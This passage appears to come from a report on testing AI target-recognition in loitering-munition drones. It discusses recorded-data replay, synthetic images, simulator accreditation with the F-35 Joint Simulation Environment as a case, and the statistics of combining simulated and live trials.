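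The choice of what to measure in a replay seems to matter a great deal. The NAVSIM score, which is based on a plan's likely consequences, predicted closed-loop results much better than a measure of the plan's similarity to the recording. By analogy, testers replaying drone flights would do better to count the passes on which the system treats a tractor as a qualifying target than to measure the percentage of frames it labels correctly.

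Replay is probably also more reliable for comparing successive versions of one design than for choosing between competing designs. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, a self-driving car company, that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models. They say this relationship does not hold across different designs.

### Delays, sensors and gaps in the archive

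Even a test of perception alone can mislead if the timing is wrong. Suppose the network needs 20 milliseconds per frame on a powerful computer but 60 on the drone, where a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. The drone can then process only every second frame, so a track that needs 30 frames labelled "tank" to qualify takes two seconds in flight instead of one. If a replay slows its virtual clock to let the software keep up, the software will process every frame and testers won't see the delay. The final software therefore needs at least one replay at full speed on the drone's own processor. The autonomy guidebook warns of a similar problem in simulation, where decision software built to run in real time may behave unrealistically when testers speed it up.

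Replacing a weapon's camera with a sharper one reduces the value of old recordings more than replacing it with a less sharp one, because testers can blur recordings but cannot add detail that the old camera never captured. Even after blurring, the noise in the recordings may differ from the new camera's.

An archive also contains only what someone chose to record, and that choice may depend on the model that testers want to evaluate. To save space, a drone might store a clip only when its detector reports a target. Suppose it flies past 1,000 tanks and detects 900. The archive will hold those 900 and none of the 100 it missed. A new version of the detector finds 864 of the 900 and would also have found 60 of the other 100, so its true recall is 92.4 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the old version. On the archive, however, the new version looks worse, because it scores 96 per cent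 and the old one scores 100 per cent. To avoid this, the drone should also save clips at random times, whatever the detector reports.

### Altering and selecting recordings

Testers can partly make up for these limits by changing the recordings or choosing them more carefully. Each method depends on assumptions that testers should check.

#### Perturbing the data

The simplest change is to disturb the recorded data, for example by adding noise, lowering the contrast or dropping frames. The autonomy guidebook describes a related technique, automatic domain randomisation, which generates many varied scenarios to widen test coverage.

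Perturbing a recording is a valid test only if the right answer stays the same and the altered frames look like something the sensor could have produced. Dropping frames meets both conditions. Fog is harder to simulate because it hides distant objects more than near ones, so testers need the distance to every part of the scene and can't just add a uniform grey haze. If they add so much fog that the tank disappears, they should no longer count a missed detection as the detector's error.

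#### Rendering new viewpoints

A more ambitious method is to build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recorded frames, then calculate what the camera would have seen from other positions. If the drone leaves the recorded path, the test can continue for a while with these calculated images. *Simulating Realistic Test Data from Transformed Real-World Sensor Data* (2024) describes a simpler, related method for cars, which transforms recorded sensor data to match the vehicle states needed for a test of, for example, automatic emergency braking. This description is not evidence that the transformed data are realistic enough.

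The method assumes that the original camera recorded every surface visible in the new view. If it never recorded the area behind a wall, the software has to leave that area blank or invent what is there. Moving the viewpoint ten metres sideways changes the viewing direction by about 0.6 degrees when the tank is a kilometre away, but by about 11 degrees when it is 50 metres away. The calculated images are therefore likely to be least reliable at the end of an attack. Radar is particularly difficult because its echoes can change sharply with angle.

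Testers can check the method by flying past the same scene twice on different paths. They build a model of the scene from one flight, use it to calculate the views along the other flight's path, and see whether the detector makes the same errors on the calculated images as on the real ones. The method cannot test against an enemy who reacts, because the tank in the calculated scene still moves as it did in the recording.

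#### Choosing traces by their conditions

Testers can also select recordings from an archive according to the conditions in which the system should operate. ASAM describes replay tests for vehicles that work this way, with no need to write a scenario for each test. Testers of a weapon could tag their recordings with the factors from a pairwise or n-way plan and pick a small set that covers every combination in the archive.

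A trace can cover more than one configuration because some conditions change during a flight. In the earlier example with eight factors, a single configuration contains 28 pairs of levels. A trace that passes through three distance bands while the other seven factors stay the same contains 42 pairs, but it is still only one trial.

This approach assumes that the tags record the conditions that affect the model's performance. If the archive has no recording of a partly hidden tank in a town at night, testers will have to fly a new trial or simulate the scene.

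## What still needs simulation or live trials?

A recording can show whether the drone's software recognises a tank, but the recorded tank won't react to the drone. Recordings also contain few dangerous events, because testers can't put a bus full of people beside a tank that a weapon is about to attack. Replaying data to the recognition software alone won't show whether a hot processor slows it down in flight. An operator watching a replay can't change what happens next, so testers can't tell whether she would have stopped a bad attack in time.

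To fill these gaps, testers have to model what the recording lacks or make it happen in a live trial. Most methods do some of both:

| Method | Real parts | Modelled parts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | The recognition software | The target, the scene and the camera |
| Closed-loop simulation | The weapon's software, sometimes its processor and operator | The flight, the sensor data and the enemy |
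| Live-virtual-constructive test | Some of the equipment and people | The rest |
| Live trial | The weapon, its operators, the ground and the weather | The enemy, and often the damage that weapons do |

Even live trials rely on stand-ins for the enemy. Soldiers play enemy troops, and old vehicles with heaters inside may represent enemy tanks. In trials of the F-35 fighter, testers used emulators in place of modern air-defence radars they could not obtain, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

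In a closed-loop simulation, a computer works out where each steering command takes the drone, renders the view from there and passes that view to the drone's software as the next frame. A simulated tank crew can drive towards the trees when the drone comes within a kilometre, but only because a programmer wrote that rule. A real crew might do something the programmer never thought of.

Testers who mainly want to examine target selection can skip the rendering and feed the software a list of tracks, but they have to add realistic errors. If the simulation scatters the recognition model's mistakes at random over the frames, the tracker will filter out nearly all of them. The simulated weapon will look much safer than the real one, whose mistakes tend to persist from frame to frame.

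Mixed tests are known as live-virtual-constructive, or LVC. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people using simulated equipment. A real drone might fly over a range with two real tanks on it, while a soldier in a simulator drives a third and a computer controls ten more. The 11 simulated tanks exist only as data, so testers have to decide where to insert them. Inserting them as tracks bypasses the perception component and tests only target selection. If testers insert them into the camera's images instead, each tank has to match the real light, haze and camera movement, or the network may respond to the mismatch rather than to the tank.

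### Synthetic images for training and for testing

Synthetic images are cheap to make in large numbers, and their labels are exact because a computer placed every object, so developers have often used them for training. *RarePlanes*, an early experiment with satellite images by Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, measured how well such training works. It used 253 real scenes, which contained about 14,700 aircraft, and 50,000 synthetic images made with a video-game engine, which contained about 630,000.

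They trained a standard detection network in three ways and tested it each time on real images. The scores are mean average precision out of 100, which rewards a detector for finding objects, avoiding false alarms and drawing accurate boxes:

| Training data | Finding aircraft | Finding civil aircraft and sorting them by size |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Synthetic | 54.9 | 35.9 |
| Synthetic, then about 10% of the real data | 69.2 | 63.1 |

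The network trained only on synthetic images sometimes mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft. Adding a small amount of real data to the training removed some of these errors and recovered most of the lost score. Synthetic images can therefore greatly reduce the number of real images developers need for training.

Synthetic images that are useful for training may still make poor test images. A flawed training image does limited harm if testers then measure the finished detector on real images, but a flawed test image distorts the measurement. If the rendered airfields lack the snow patches and vehicles that cause false alarms, a detector will score better on them than it should. Shermeyer and colleagues set aside 5,000 synthetic images for validation but did not report the scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether a score on synthetic images predicts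 one on real images.

The radar experiment by Rainey and colleagues offers some discouraging evidence on this. Of the four networks they examined closely, the one that came second on simulated test images came last on real ones, even at familiar angles. However, all four had trained on simulated images, which probably made the simulated test too easy. A network trained on real images might do worse on simulated ones, because those would be unfamiliar.

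A programme can measure the difference for its own model by rendering copies of scenes that it has also photographed. Equal scores on the two sets would not be enough, because the detector could be missing different objects in each. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 tanks in the photographs and 10 in the rendered copies, but only one tank in both. Chance alone would produce about that much overlap, so the synthetic images give the right average but don't help testers predict which tanks the detector will miss.

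In early 2025, DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to its annual report said the office was exploring whether generative AI, combined with live data, could provide more robust test datasets. An image generator is trained on existing pictures, so it will probably be least reliable for camouflage and battle damage that those pictures lack. The labels on its images also need checking, because a generator prompted for a half-hidden tank may produce a vehicle that does not exist.

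### Who decides that a simulation is good enough?

Before testers use a simulation as evidence in an operational test, it has to go through three checks:

- Verification establishes whether the program does what its designers intended. If they specified a certain level of camera noise, does the simulated camera produce it?
- Validation checks the simulation against the real world. Testers might fly the drone past a tank, recreate the pass in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the software first detects the tank.
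- Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a particular purpose.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets general policy on all three, and its *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers their use in operational and live fire testing. Older guidance from DOT&E required the organisation that runs the operational test to set the acceptance criteria and make its own assessment, tailored to the specific intended use. A simulator accredited for estimating how well the drone finds uncovered tanks in clear weather therefore cannot be used as evidence of how well the drone finds tanks under nets in fog.

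Comparing simulated and live success rates is a weak way to validate a simulator. Suppose a drone succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated missions but only 80 per cent of real ones. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 70 live trials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They can learn more from each flight by comparing measurements such as detection distances, tracking errors and the model's frame-by-frame scores.

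A more basic problem is that testers cannot validate a simulator in the conditions where they need it most, which are those without live data. If they have flown only in clear air and light haze, they can compare the simulator with live results in those conditions, but a good match does not guarantee that its predictions for thick smoke are right.

Testers can make progress on this problem because the same physics applies across conditions. Engineers can measure in a laboratory how much infrared radiation a type of smoke absorbs, then use the result to check that part of the simulator separately. Testers can also have the simulator predict results in a new condition before they fly in it. If several of these predictions prove accurate, testers have some reason to trust the next one.

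This reasoning is weaker for a learned model. An engineer may judge a rendered tank accurate because its size and temperature are right, while the network reacts to an unnatural texture at the tank's edges. Retraining can change that reaction, so a simulator that worked well with one version of the network must be rechecked with the next. Simulations of the enemy's decisions are even harder to validate, because those decisions don't follow physical laws that testers could measure in advance.

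### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The most prominent American example of operational testing by simulation is the F-35, a crewed fighter. For its first full operational test, testers wanted to pit it against modern air defences and aircraft in the numbers that a powerful enemy would have, but open-air ranges could not reproduce this. The Pentagon therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), where real pilots in cockpits fly a simulated F-35, which runs the aircraft's software, through a simulated battle. In its fiscal year 2020 annual report, DOT&E called the JSE the only place to evaluate the aircraft adequately, apart from actual combat with such an enemy.

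The test plan required 64 missions in the simulator, which was supposed to be ready by the end of 2017. DOT&E reported that testers finished the required flights over the Nevada range in September 2019, but that the simulator was still not ready. A year later it had its buildings, cockpits and digital terrain, but its models of the F-35, the threats and the weapons did not yet work together properly. The pandemic made this harder to fix by keeping the separate teams from travelling.

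Accreditation was also difficult, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023). Pilots flew the last of the 64 missions on 21 September 2023, almost six years after the simulator was originally due. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the final test report followed in February 2024 and approval for full-rate production in March.

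Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft in the meantime and had produced more than 900 by the time the missions ended, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Dan Grazier, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Defense News that year that if the tests found problems, hundreds of fighters already in use might need extensive retrofitting. Testing this late can still inform repairs and tactics, but it can hardly influence the decision to buy the first 900 aircraft.

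DOT&E credits the simulator with making adequate testing of the F-35 possible, through scenarios with denser threats than open-air trials could have staged. The report on the results is classified, so outsiders cannot check how closely the simulator matched real flights or what it revealed that the open-air ranges had missed.

The simulator also needs new work whenever the aircraft changes. In 2024, DOT&E expected the simulator's model of a software version called 30R08 to be accredited in fiscal year 2026. The following year, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* moved the date to fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That version first flew in December 2021, so testers will have waited nearly five years, or longer, for an accredited simulation of it.

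A small drone should need a much simpler simulator than a fighter with a pilot, a radar and electronic warfare equipment. But the drone's developers may retrain its recognition model every few weeks. If accrediting the simulator for each version took even six months, the evidence would always be about a model that the drone no longer carried.

### Adding simulated successes to live ones

Testers usually have a few live trials and many simulated ones, and must decide how much weight to give the simulated ones. For example, the drone might succeed in all 10 live trials and in 180 of 200 simulated ones.

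A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate seemed before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, s successes and f failures give a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution for the true success rate. Testers can use the 5th percentile of this distribution as a lower bound, since there is only a 5 per cent probability that the true rate lies below it.

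For the live trials alone, the distribution is Beta(11, 1). The probability that the rate is below L is L¹¹, and setting this to 0.05 gives L = 0.76. If each simulated run counts as much as a live one, there are 190 successes and 20 failures. The distribution is then Beta(191, 21), and the lower bound rises to 0.87. Testers can also count each simulated run as a fraction of a live one:

| Weight of each simulated run | Distribution | Lower bound |
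|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | Beta(29, 3) | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | Beta(101, 11) | 0.85 |
| 1 | Beta(191, 21) | 0.87 |

Adding the simulated runs at full weight lowers the average of the distribution from 0.92 to 0.90 because the drone failed more often in simulation. The lower bound still rises because an estimate from 210 trials is much less uncertain than one from 10.

The added confidence depends entirely on the simulation being accurate, and the live trials do little to test that. A drone with a true success rate of 80 per cent would pass all 10 of them about 11 per cent of the time. Suppose experts will vouch only that the simulator overstates the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The 200 simulated runs alone give a lower bound of 0.86, and subtracting 0.10 for possible error leaves 0.76, the same bound that the 10 live trials gave alone. More simulated runs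 would not reduce that possible error.

Combining the two sets of results also assumes that they come from the same mix of conditions, but testers normally use simulation for missions they cannot stage, such as an attack through heavy jamming. If the live trials were easy and the simulated ones hard, the combined success rate would be too low for the easy conditions and too high for the hard ones, even if the simulator were perfect.

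A better approach is to use the live trials to correct the simulator. Suppose testers simulate 16 configurations and fly four of them many times. The simulator predicts success rates of 95, 90, 85 and 70 per cent for those four, and the flights give 90, 86, 80 and 64. The predictions are about five points too high, so testers can subtract five from the predictions for the other 12. This assumes that the error stays about the same in conditions they did not fly. They can test that assumption by calculating the correction from three of the flown configurations, applying it to the prediction for the fourth, and comparing the result with the fourth's flights.

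Engineers call this kind of work multi-fidelity modelling, where fidelity means how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), from Purdue University, Virginia Tech and DOT&E, considered how to apply it to machine learning. In their example, software detects people and vehicles in a drone's video, tracks them and places them on a map. They created lower fidelities by blurring the video and by also filming with a drone that had a poorer camera. They also compared models on video-game scenes and on footage from a war.

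They recommend that programmes record the fidelity of each test, measure how the tests relate to one another, and combine them into one "body of evidence". Developers who will not release their raw test data could share summaries. For instance, a map of where in the picture the detector failed showed that most errors were near the edges. A government tester could use that to plan flights in which targets enter from the side.

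The paper is a proposal and does not calculate a combined success rate. Seif and colleagues say that methods for merging such evidence exist in fields like materials design but still need adapting to AI. Blurring a video is also a smaller change than going from a simulated battle to a real one, so their example does not address the hardest part of the problem.

### More simulation, or more flights?

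One argument for more simulation is that a fleet of drones cannot fly all 15,552 configurations produced by the eight factors in the earlier example. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". A simulator can also put a bus beside the target in every run without endangering anyone, and repeat a run exactly after a software change. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including models of the enemy, so that each programme does not have to build its own.

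Shared tools would save money, but they could also spread mistakes. If every programme tested its drones against the same model of a tank crew, the drones might all pass and then all fail against a crew that behaved differently. Keeping at least one model of the enemy hidden from developers would help, for the same reason that testers withhold images.

Sceptics can also point to the F-35, whose managers promised to rely more on simulation for later software and expected to need fewer flight tests. DOT&E found that the programme made no significant additions to its simulation facilities, and development turned into a cycle of flying, fixing and flying again. A supporter of simulation would answer that the programme failed to fund it. Both points seem fair, and budgeting for fewer flights in anticipation of a simulator is risky if the simulator then arrives six years late.

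Simulation cannot replace all live trials, because testers need live data to validate the simulation. In 2020, DOT&E warned that without such data the F-35's simulator could give misleading results to pilots, Congress and the officials who decide on purchases.

Live trials can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a launch shaking a connector loose or a nearby radio disturbing the drone's navigation. During fiscal year 2025, F-35 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the 30R08 software, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing, so better ground tests might have caught some of these faults before flight.

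Live trials are also needed to see how people behave in field conditions. DOT&E wants testers to measure users' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do it. An operator who might reject a doubtful target within two seconds in a quiet simulator may approve whatever the software flags after a night without sleep, while listening to a radio and watching three drones. Soldiers who play the enemy can also invent a trick on the second day because of what they saw on the first.

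Live trials are few because each one needs many things to be ready at the same time. Most F-35 test missions need eight fully equipped aircraft, and since some are always under repair, DOT&E says the programme has to plan for 12. For four electronic attack trials, the programme began moving 13 radar emulators from Nevada to California in August 2019. They were in place and updated by April 2020, and the trials took place that July. A loitering munition costs far less than a fighter, but the attack destroys it, and testers still need a range, targets, instruments and an opposing force.

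Safety rules also limit live trials. CNAS argues that the Pentagon should adapt its rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash does not kill a pilot. This could allow more trials of the drone's flight and navigation. It would help less with trials of the final attack, because the software might mistake someone on the ground for a target.

With so few flights, testers will miss uncommon faults. If a fault appears on one flight in 50, ten live trials have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers therefore have to choose how to use their flights. Flights that repeat simulated conditions are the best check on the simulator, while flights against an opponent who chooses their own tactics are more likely to reveal something the simulator lacks. A programme that can afford only ten flights might reasonably use six to check the simulator and four against such an opponent, but it should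 decide this before it knows which flights the drone is likely to pass.
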